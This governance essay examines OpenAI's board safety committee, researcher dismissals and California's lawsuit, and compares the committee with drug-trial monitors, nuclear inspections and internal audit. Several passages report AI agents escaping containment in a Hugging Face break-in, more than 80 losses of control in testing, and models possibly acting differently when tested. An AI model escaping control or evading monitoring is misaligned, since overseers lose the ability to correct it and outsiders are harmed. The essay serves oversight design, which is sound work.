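Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had worked on matters that the SSC oversees. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Balesni also took part in the investigation, and Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. A week after their dismissal, they wrote to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council.

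They denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site, about model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. They also wrote that their dealings with outside organisations had stayed within their jobs, and that the company was working out its rules for the investigation as it went along. Wang said she had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox and reported it within minutes. She said she had already asked the company to remove her access to the inbox. This is one side of a personnel dispute, and OpenAI may have information that would alter this account.

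The letter ends with three recommendations. The researchers wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety assessors inside the company, to avoid making its models' reasoning any harder to monitor, and to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, with clear rules so that employees know what is allowed. The recommendations do not include a request for the committee to reinstate anyone.

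Balesni also wrote in the letter that he had been discussing a planned agreement between AI companies, meant to keep models' reasoning monitorable, with board members and top executives. At least one working researcher could therefore speak to directors without going through managers. A committee can learn things from such conversations that it would never read in a formal briefing, but the dismissals may have discouraged researchers from having them.

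On November 16, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. But Altman had promised this kind of access on September 12, weeks before the researchers wrote their letter, so the letter or the committee at most helped ensure that OpenAI kept his promise.

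### Who works for the committee?

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but they work for the company whose decisions the committee reviews. The nonprofit has no publicly known oversight staff, and Kolter confirmed at the trial that it had made its first full-time hires only a few months earlier. Most of the hires it has announced are for giving out grants, and as of September 2026 it had not appointed a chief executive.

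Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and he called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. Not For Private Gain calls this a worrying sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten the nonprofit's duty to supervise. That may be too harsh, since a lawyer had asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, and the PBC does that research. But his answer is still odd for the chair of a board whose committee can overrule the PBC on safety.

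OpenAI could have assigned employees to help the committee without announcing it, and the agreement under which the PBC supplies the nonprofit with staff and resources is not public. Borrowed employees would be useful for explaining a test or finding a document, but less useful for challenging the PBC, because their managers there could still decide their pay and promotion.

Kolter and Christiano can judge technical work themselves, so they need fewer staff than a committee of generalists would. But discovering what a report omits takes much longer than judging what it contains. If a review of a major model involved 40 test reports, and each took a day to check carefully, a director who set aside two days could check only two of them. A team of four could check all 40 in two weeks and tell the directors which ones deserved their attention.

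The outside assessors could do some of this work, but their value to the SSC depends on whether they can take serious concerns directly to its members. If they have to go through OpenAI's executives first, the committee will be better informed than before but will still get its information from the people it is supposed to oversee.

### California's lawsuit

In November 2026, California sued the PBC and the Foundation under state laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies because it put growth ahead of safety. The state has not yet proved these allegations.

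OpenAI had already accepted some of these criticisms in August, when it wrote that the incident should never have occurred and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. But it also said that it had tested the environment meant to contain the agents and that they escaped through previously unknown flaws, whereas the state calls the attack entirely foreseeable.

The state and OpenAI also describe the discovery of the attack differently. According to the state, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and that it connected the activity to Hugging Face's incident the next day and then notified Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on July 16. If OpenAI's account is right, its monitoring did detect the attack,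 but too late to prevent the harm.

The most important allegation for the SSC may be California's claim that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these cases may have been trivial. A part-time committee cannot investigate each one and shouldn't try to, but someone independent of the teams involved has to decide which cases its members need to see, so the complaint gives the committee another reason to want its own staff.

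California also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. This does not show that executives also withhold information from the committee, since companies often tell their own directors things they would not volunteer to a state that might sue them. The attorney general can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense under the 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring, so California could have more people examining OpenAI's safety than the committee does.

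To show that the danger is real, the state's complaint includes a warning from "current and former employees" about a possible loss of control in the very near term. The state does not name Christiano there, but the words are identical to a sentence in the statement he published when he joined the board. His public warning has therefore become part of a case against the organisation he helps to govern. Lawyers may well advise the next expert who joins such a board to say less, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn what its experts think.

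OpenAI could voluntarily answer many of the questions about the committee. The restructuring agreements require the PBC to publish a report on progress towards its mission at least once a year. By September 2026, a month before the first anniversary of the restructuring, it had not published one. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to explain when and how the SSC had delayed models, what executives told it about each incident, and what resources it had. The group also asked whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's Pentagon contract, and asked the company to publish the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

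Otherwise, court cases may be the most likely way to find out whether the committee has changed what OpenAI does. The two formal delays became public because lawyers could question Kolter under oath. If California's case goes ahead, the state can ask for the committee's minutes and anything that executives sent its members in May and June, when the agents were already finding ways to escape.

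## What do expert bodies that can stop a project have that board committees lack?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but it learns about the model mostly from OpenAI, which wants to release it. The outside experts who monitor a large drug trial can usually only recommend stopping it, but they see results that the drug company cannot. The American nuclear industry relies on an institute that inspects every company's reactors and tells the chief executives what is wrong.

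### What a trial monitoring committee sees

In a typical trial of a new drug, researchers give it to half the patients, chosen at random, and give the other half a standard treatment or a placebo. Ideally, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which, and nor does the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside experts, does know. It compares the two halves while the trial is running and recommends whether to continue, change or stop it. According to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, the committee is often the only group that sees this comparison. An independent statistician prepares the figures.

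The secrecy protects the research, because a sponsor who knew how the trial was going might change it to get a better result. The committee also protects patients. In 1967 a group advising the US National Institutes of Health proposed such committees because it doubted that people closely involved in a trial could judge its early results objectively. American rules require a committee only in some emergency trials where patients can't give consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious illness.

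Members should have no financial tie to the sponsor or its direct competitors, apart from their fee. People known to have strong views about the treatment are usually unsuitable too. By that standard, Paul Christiano's published estimates of the risk from AI might count against him as a member of OpenAI's committee. But the FDA warns that defining independence too strictly excludes the most knowledgeable researchers. This problem is probably worse in AI, where so many experts have worked for a developer.

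### Deciding beforehand when to stop

The committee and the sponsor agree on a written charter before the committee first compares results, and ideally before the first patient joins. The charter often includes a statistical rule for stopping the trial, because a committee that checks the results enough times will eventually see a striking difference by chance.

Statisticians calculate a z-value by dividing a difference by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance. If a drug has no effect, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so researchers often treat 1.96 as the threshold for a real effect. But a committee that used this threshold at each of five evenly spaced checks of the data would have about a 14% chance of finding an effect when the drug had none.

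The O'Brien-Fleming method keeps the total at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence at early looks. For five looks, the boundary at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*). Suppose a trial has two equal groups and will end after 200 deaths. The z-value is then roughly the difference in deaths between the groups divided by the square root of the number of deaths so far.

| Look | Deaths so far | Boundary for z | Smallest split that crosses it |
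|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 4.56 | 35 to 5 |
| 2 | 80 | 3.23 | 55 to 25 |
| 3 | 120 | 2.63 | 75 to 45 |
| 4 | 160 | 2.28 | 95 to 65 |
| 5 | 200 | 2.04 | 115 to 85 |

In this example the rule requires the same gap of 30 deaths at every look, which is an overwhelming difference among the first 40 deaths but a modest one among 200. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* notes that the final threshold is close to the one used in a trial with no early looks, so checking along the way does the trial little harm.

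The boundary limits both the sponsor and the committee. A sponsor can't see a split of 55 to 25 and then decide that it isn't convincing, and a nervous committee has a reason not to stop at 12 to 4. The rules are usually looser for harm than for benefit, because withdrawing a drug that seems to be killing people requires less proof than declaring that it works. The committee also weighs possible benefits, so the boundary guides its judgement but doesn't replace it.

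### Torcetrapib

On Thursday, November 30, 2006, Pfizer's chief executive said that torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, could be among the most important advances against heart disease in decades. On Friday evening, the committee monitoring the drug's main trial recommended stopping it. Among about 15,000 patients, 82 taking torcetrapib with a standard cholesterol drug had died, compared with 51 taking the standard drug alone. Pfizer's leaders met by phone at 8 a.m. on Saturday and decided within three hours to end the trial. By that night they had abandoned the drug, in which Pfizer had invested nearly $1 billion, according to *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006).

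The z-value for these deaths is about 2.7. If torcetrapib had prevented 31 deaths instead, the result would have crossed the O'Brien-Fleming boundary at the third of five looks, but not at the first or second. The real committee looked more often, analysing deaths every month and events such as strokes and heart attacks every quarter, according to DAIC's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006).

This is clearer evidence of influence than anything known about OpenAI's committee. Nobody at Pfizer had seen the data before December 2, and about a month earlier the monitoring committee had officially told the company there was no reason to stop, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). So Pfizer's executives can't have been about to stop the trial over these deaths themselves. The trial was due to run until 2009, so the committee may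 have brought the decision forward by more than two years.

The decision was still formally Pfizer's. A December 2025 study of 13 committee charters, *Charting the content of data monitoring committee charters for clinical trials*, found that all of them gave the committee only an advisory role. But a sponsor that ignored a warning would be knowingly exposing patients to a suspected danger, and several outside experts would know it. The FDA can also ask for the committee's records once the trial ends. Some trials make it even harder to refuse the committee's advice. The protocol *Comparing the efficacy of a web-assisted calprotectin-based treatment algorithm (IBD-live)*, for a study of teenagers with bowel disease, requires a sponsor that departs from the advice to send it to an ethics committee and explain why the sponsor isn't following it.

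### When a sponsor fights back

A sponsor can also try to stop the committee from giving advice. The BRAIN trial tested anatibant, a drug for head injuries, against a placebo. In November 2007 its monitoring committee, worried by results for 140 patients, showed some of those results to the trial's steering committee, which suspended recruitment. The sponsoring company, Xytis, got into a legal dispute with the London university running the trial. *The BRAIN TRIAL* (Shakur, Andrews and colleagues, 2009) reports that the High Court in London temporarily barred both committees from deciding or recommending that the trial should end. Xytis also obtained the code showing who had received the drug and analysed the data itself three times.

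The court dismissed the claims against the university in March 2008 and lifted the ban. When the monitoring committee reviewed all 228 patients that June, it recommended that recruitment restart, but Xytis had withdrawn its funding by the time the trial ended. About 26% of patients on the drug had a serious adverse event, compared with 19% on the placebo. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the committee may have raised a false alarm. The dispute still delayed its review by months, which would have mattered much more if the drug had been dangerous and patients had still been receiving it.

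These committees also have more ordinary weaknesses. *Data monitoring committees* (DeMets, 2013) describes charters that increasingly read like legal contracts and a serious shortage of trained members. Members can be sued, often without a promise from the sponsor to cover their costs. Only one of the 13 charters in the 2025 study mentioned such a promise.

### Nuclear power's inspections of itself

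All the companies that operate American nuclear power plants belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They oversee INPO but have also given it "ample authority" to press them for change, according to the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the plants.

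Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* reports that INPO evaluates each plant every two years. The evaluation teams combine INPO staff with people from other utilities. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute, utilities help develop the standards but INPO decides them, and it briefs chief executives and asks them personally to act. INPO also rates the plants, so a chief executive or board can easily see when theirs is falling behind.

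Each plant also has its own review committees. One, made up mostly of the plant's managers, examines proposed changes to equipment and procedures. Another, which usually includes outside specialists, takes a broader view and reports to a senior executive. These committees are more like an ordinary board committee than INPO is, because the utility chooses their members.

Industry leaders credit INPO's success to the involvement of chief executives. Michael Morris, chairman of the utility American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at the company's two reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The comparison is useful because it involves the same executive at the same company. But Morris might have watched the reactors closely even without INPO, since a reactor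 accident could have ruined the company.

American reactors have had far fewer unplanned shutdowns since the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the two effects are hard to separate. INPO keeps its evaluations private, so outsiders can't count how often a utility changed its plans because of one.

### Davis-Besse

In February 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the steel of the reactor vessel. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* explains that leaks from cracked tubes had badly corroded the vessel's head, a vital barrier against the release of radiation. Corrosion on that scale takes years, and INPO had existed for more than twenty, so its evaluators and the plant's own committees should have had several chances to find it.

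The NRC came closer to preventing it. In the fall of 2001, its inspectors were so worried that they prepared an emergency order to shut the plant for inspection. Senior officials held off and gave the plant more time, partly because they did not want to hurt its finances, according to a report by the agency's inspector general described in SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*. A board with a technical specialist and a veto could fail in the same way, since the NRC already had experts who suspected the problem and the legal power to act on their advice.

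The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) names Davis-Besse and the Millstone plant in Connecticut as the two worst examples of poor safety culture at American reactors in two decades. The same critics say the NRC got many plant owners to repair their safety cultures. These cases show that a serious problem can get past a regulator, an industry inspector and the plant's own reviewers, but two bad cases among dozens of plants don't show that inspection is useless.

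### Five features compared

| | Trial monitoring committee | INPO | Board safety committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to data | Sees results hidden from the sponsor | Inspects plants itself | Mostly sees what executives present |
| Threshold set beforehand | Often, for the main outcomes | Written standards | Sometimes, in company policies |
| Dedicated staff | Independent statistician | Its own staff and borrowed experts | Rarely |
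| Protection from removal | Charter sets the procedure, and the FDA should hear the reasons | No single utility controls it | Little, because other directors choose the members |
| Cost to management of refusing advice | Possible lawsuits, and questions from regulators or ethics committees | Loss of standing with other chief executives | Low if the refusal stays private |

Unlike the other two bodies, the SSC can order a halt. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general also give it more protection than most board committees have. But it has no publicly known staff of its own.

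Direct access to data seems the most important of the five, because a threshold does little good when management controls the measurement. Silicon Valley Bank's managers got back under a risk limit by changing an assumption. Pfizer couldn't have done this with torcetrapib, because the committee already had the death counts. Access also has to cover the relevant operations. BP's independent expert reported to the board, but only on refineries.

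Consequences for refusing advice may matter almost as much. The monitoring committee had no power over Pfizer, yet the company followed its advice within hours and accepted a huge loss. It must have done so partly because the evidence was strong and the executives didn't want to harm patients. But any executive tempted to wait would also have known that the advice was on record and that a regulator could read it later.

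### Where the comparison with AI fails

Trial committees have an agreed measure of harm. They can count deaths in two groups that differ only by chance and by the drug. AI developers have no comparison group for a catastrophe, and can't wait for several to happen before setting a limit. Instead, they measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended computer system, and then argue about how dangerous that makes it. Unlike a tumour or a heart, a capable model might also behave differently when it recognises a test.

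The BRAIN trial suggests what a committee can do without such a measure. The trial had no formal stopping rule, because its designers couldn't list every way the drug might hurt people. The committee's job was to speak up if its members judged that the drug was harmful on balance. An AI committee could combine the two approaches, with fixed limits for anticipated dangers and a duty to use its judgement about the rest. However, a sponsor can dispute a judgement more easily than a fixed limit, and BRAIN's sponsor took its dispute to court.

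Development also continues between releases. A drug doesn't change during a trial, but a developer may train a model further every day and use it internally for months. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, a developer would release six or seven between two INPO-style inspections. Stopping a release also doesn't end the danger the way stopping a trial does, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

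An AI company could copy only part of a drug trial's secrecy, because developers need their own test results to do their work. An outside team could keep some tests hidden from the people training the model and send the results to the board's committee first. The committee would then know that nobody had softened them. Executives would need to see the results soon afterwards to fix any problem, but by then they could no longer decide what the directors heard.

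INPO's peer reviews may be even harder to copy. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015), a slide presentation, discusses why the approach works and why other industries can't replicate it. It points to an industry that had cancelled 97 plants and severely lost the public's trust. Utilities had good reason to believe that another accident anywhere would hurt them all, and they gained little when a distant competitor's reactor shut down. An AI developer, by contrast, can win customers when a rival delays a model, and has valuable secrets to hide from a visiting engineer. But the Hugging Face break-in brought political pressure on the whole industry, so developers may come to see safety as a shared problem too.

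### An auditor who answers to the board

Some of these features don't depend on how well anyone can measure harm. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes giving boards a team of employees who check whether the company's controls work. Internal auditors have long done this for accounts and computer systems. They report to the directors, usually through the audit committee, and management is not supposed to control them.

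Schuett explains the role with a common model of three "lines". The first line is the people who build and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists, such as a risk department, who help and challenge them. The third is internal audit. The chief risk officer might tell the board that an AI model's risk is low, and the head of internal audit would then tell the board how far to trust that claim. Auditors could look for dangers nobody had tested for, sit in on discussions of test results, or check whether the company was following its own safety framework.

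An auditor might have been particularly useful at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, when staff noticed warning signs but leaders did not understand them. For example, the auditor could have simulated an escape and recorded how long the news took to reach someone who could stop the test. Running such a drill requires much less skill in machine learning than judging whether a model is dangerous.

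Gomez and colleagues distinguish three things auditors could examine. Checking the model gives the most direct evidence, but it is expensive and slows releases, and the results quickly go out of date. Checking the systems around the model, such as monitoring and access controls, costs less, and the results stay valid longer. Checking governance, such as who can override a safety decision, is cheapest. A company could therefore start with governance and systems, where auditors already have suitable methods, and hire outside specialists to check the models.

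The most serious objection is that audits would slow releases. A four-week audit of each model would take up a quarter of a 110-day release cycle. Schuett accepts that audits would sometimes delay releases by weeks or months, but thinks the delay might be in the company's own interest. Audits of systems and governance can mostly run alongside development, and may have to run continuously. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that Steven Wolfe-Pereira, who heads an AI governance network, blamed the Hugging Face incident on a reliance on "documentation, static settings and occasional reviews".

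Internal audit wouldn't solve the problem of independence. Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and also that few people know both auditing and AI. Research in other industries has linked internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, but that may be because well-run companies are more likely to invest in it.

In the 2024 version of the article, Schuett found no public sign of an internal audit function at any leading AI developer. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was independently checking developers' company-wide controls or whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft may already have auditors who could do this work. The European code of practice gives companies that sign it a reason to use such auditors,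 because they must make someone responsible for assessing their risk controls and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. But they can choose who does the assessment.

### Outside evaluators

By late 2026, OpenAI had gone furthest in giving outsiders standing access, through its November agreement with Apollo Research and three other organisations. Anthropic's trust can reportedly ask for outside reviews of the company's risk reports, but that access is narrower because outsiders get it only on request.

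Evaluators would be more like a clinical trial's independent statistician if the board's committee chose them and received their findings directly. They would also need some protection from removal, because an evaluator who can lose access over a harsh report has a reason to soften it. The committee could offer a fixed term and require the company to explain any early dismissal.

A company could reasonably object to giving outside evaluators access to a model, since each additional person could leak it or have their account stolen. Gomez and colleagues suggest limiting what each auditor can see, restricting access to short periods, or letting auditors examine sensitive material only in a secure environment. The same precautions could work for outside evaluators, though they make the work slower and more expensive. A company could also use them to keep evaluators from finding an embarrassing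 result, so someone other than management should settle disputes about access.

### Staff who can reach directors

OpenAI's anonymous hotline and California's rule on passing staff warnings to directors are basic protected ways for staff to reach the board. A stronger system would let safety staff meet directors without their managers and have the committee review the dismissal of anyone who had recently done so. The review matters because staff may stop speaking up if they see colleagues lose their jobs, as three researchers dismissed by OpenAI have warned.

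Managers could object that such a reporting line would overwhelm part-time directors with minor complaints or let employees draw them into ordinary disputes. Schuett's auditors could help by receiving the reports first, since they don't answer to the managers involved. Because the auditors work for the company, an employee could also discuss a dangerous capability with them without revealing it to outsiders.

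### Records of what committees decide

The two comparisons suggest different conclusions about publicity. Trial committees keep confidential minutes that the regulator can request after the trial. INPO keeps its reviews private, and utilities may be franker with its inspectors because they don't expect the press to report their faults. Chinese directors, whose dissent must be public, dissent much less often than Israeli directors did in private.

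An AI committee could publish a short record some months after each decision, listing the model, whether the committee asked for a delay, how long the delay lasted and the kind of risk involved. It could leave out technical details that would help an attacker or a competitor, and give a regulator the full version. OpenAI has not published even a basic list of the delays its committee requested. Such a record would cost almost nothing and wouldn't slow any release, so the objections to audits and outside evaluators apply much less to it. Directors might still settle disagreements informally to keep them off the record, which is a good reason to include requests for more data as well as formal delays.
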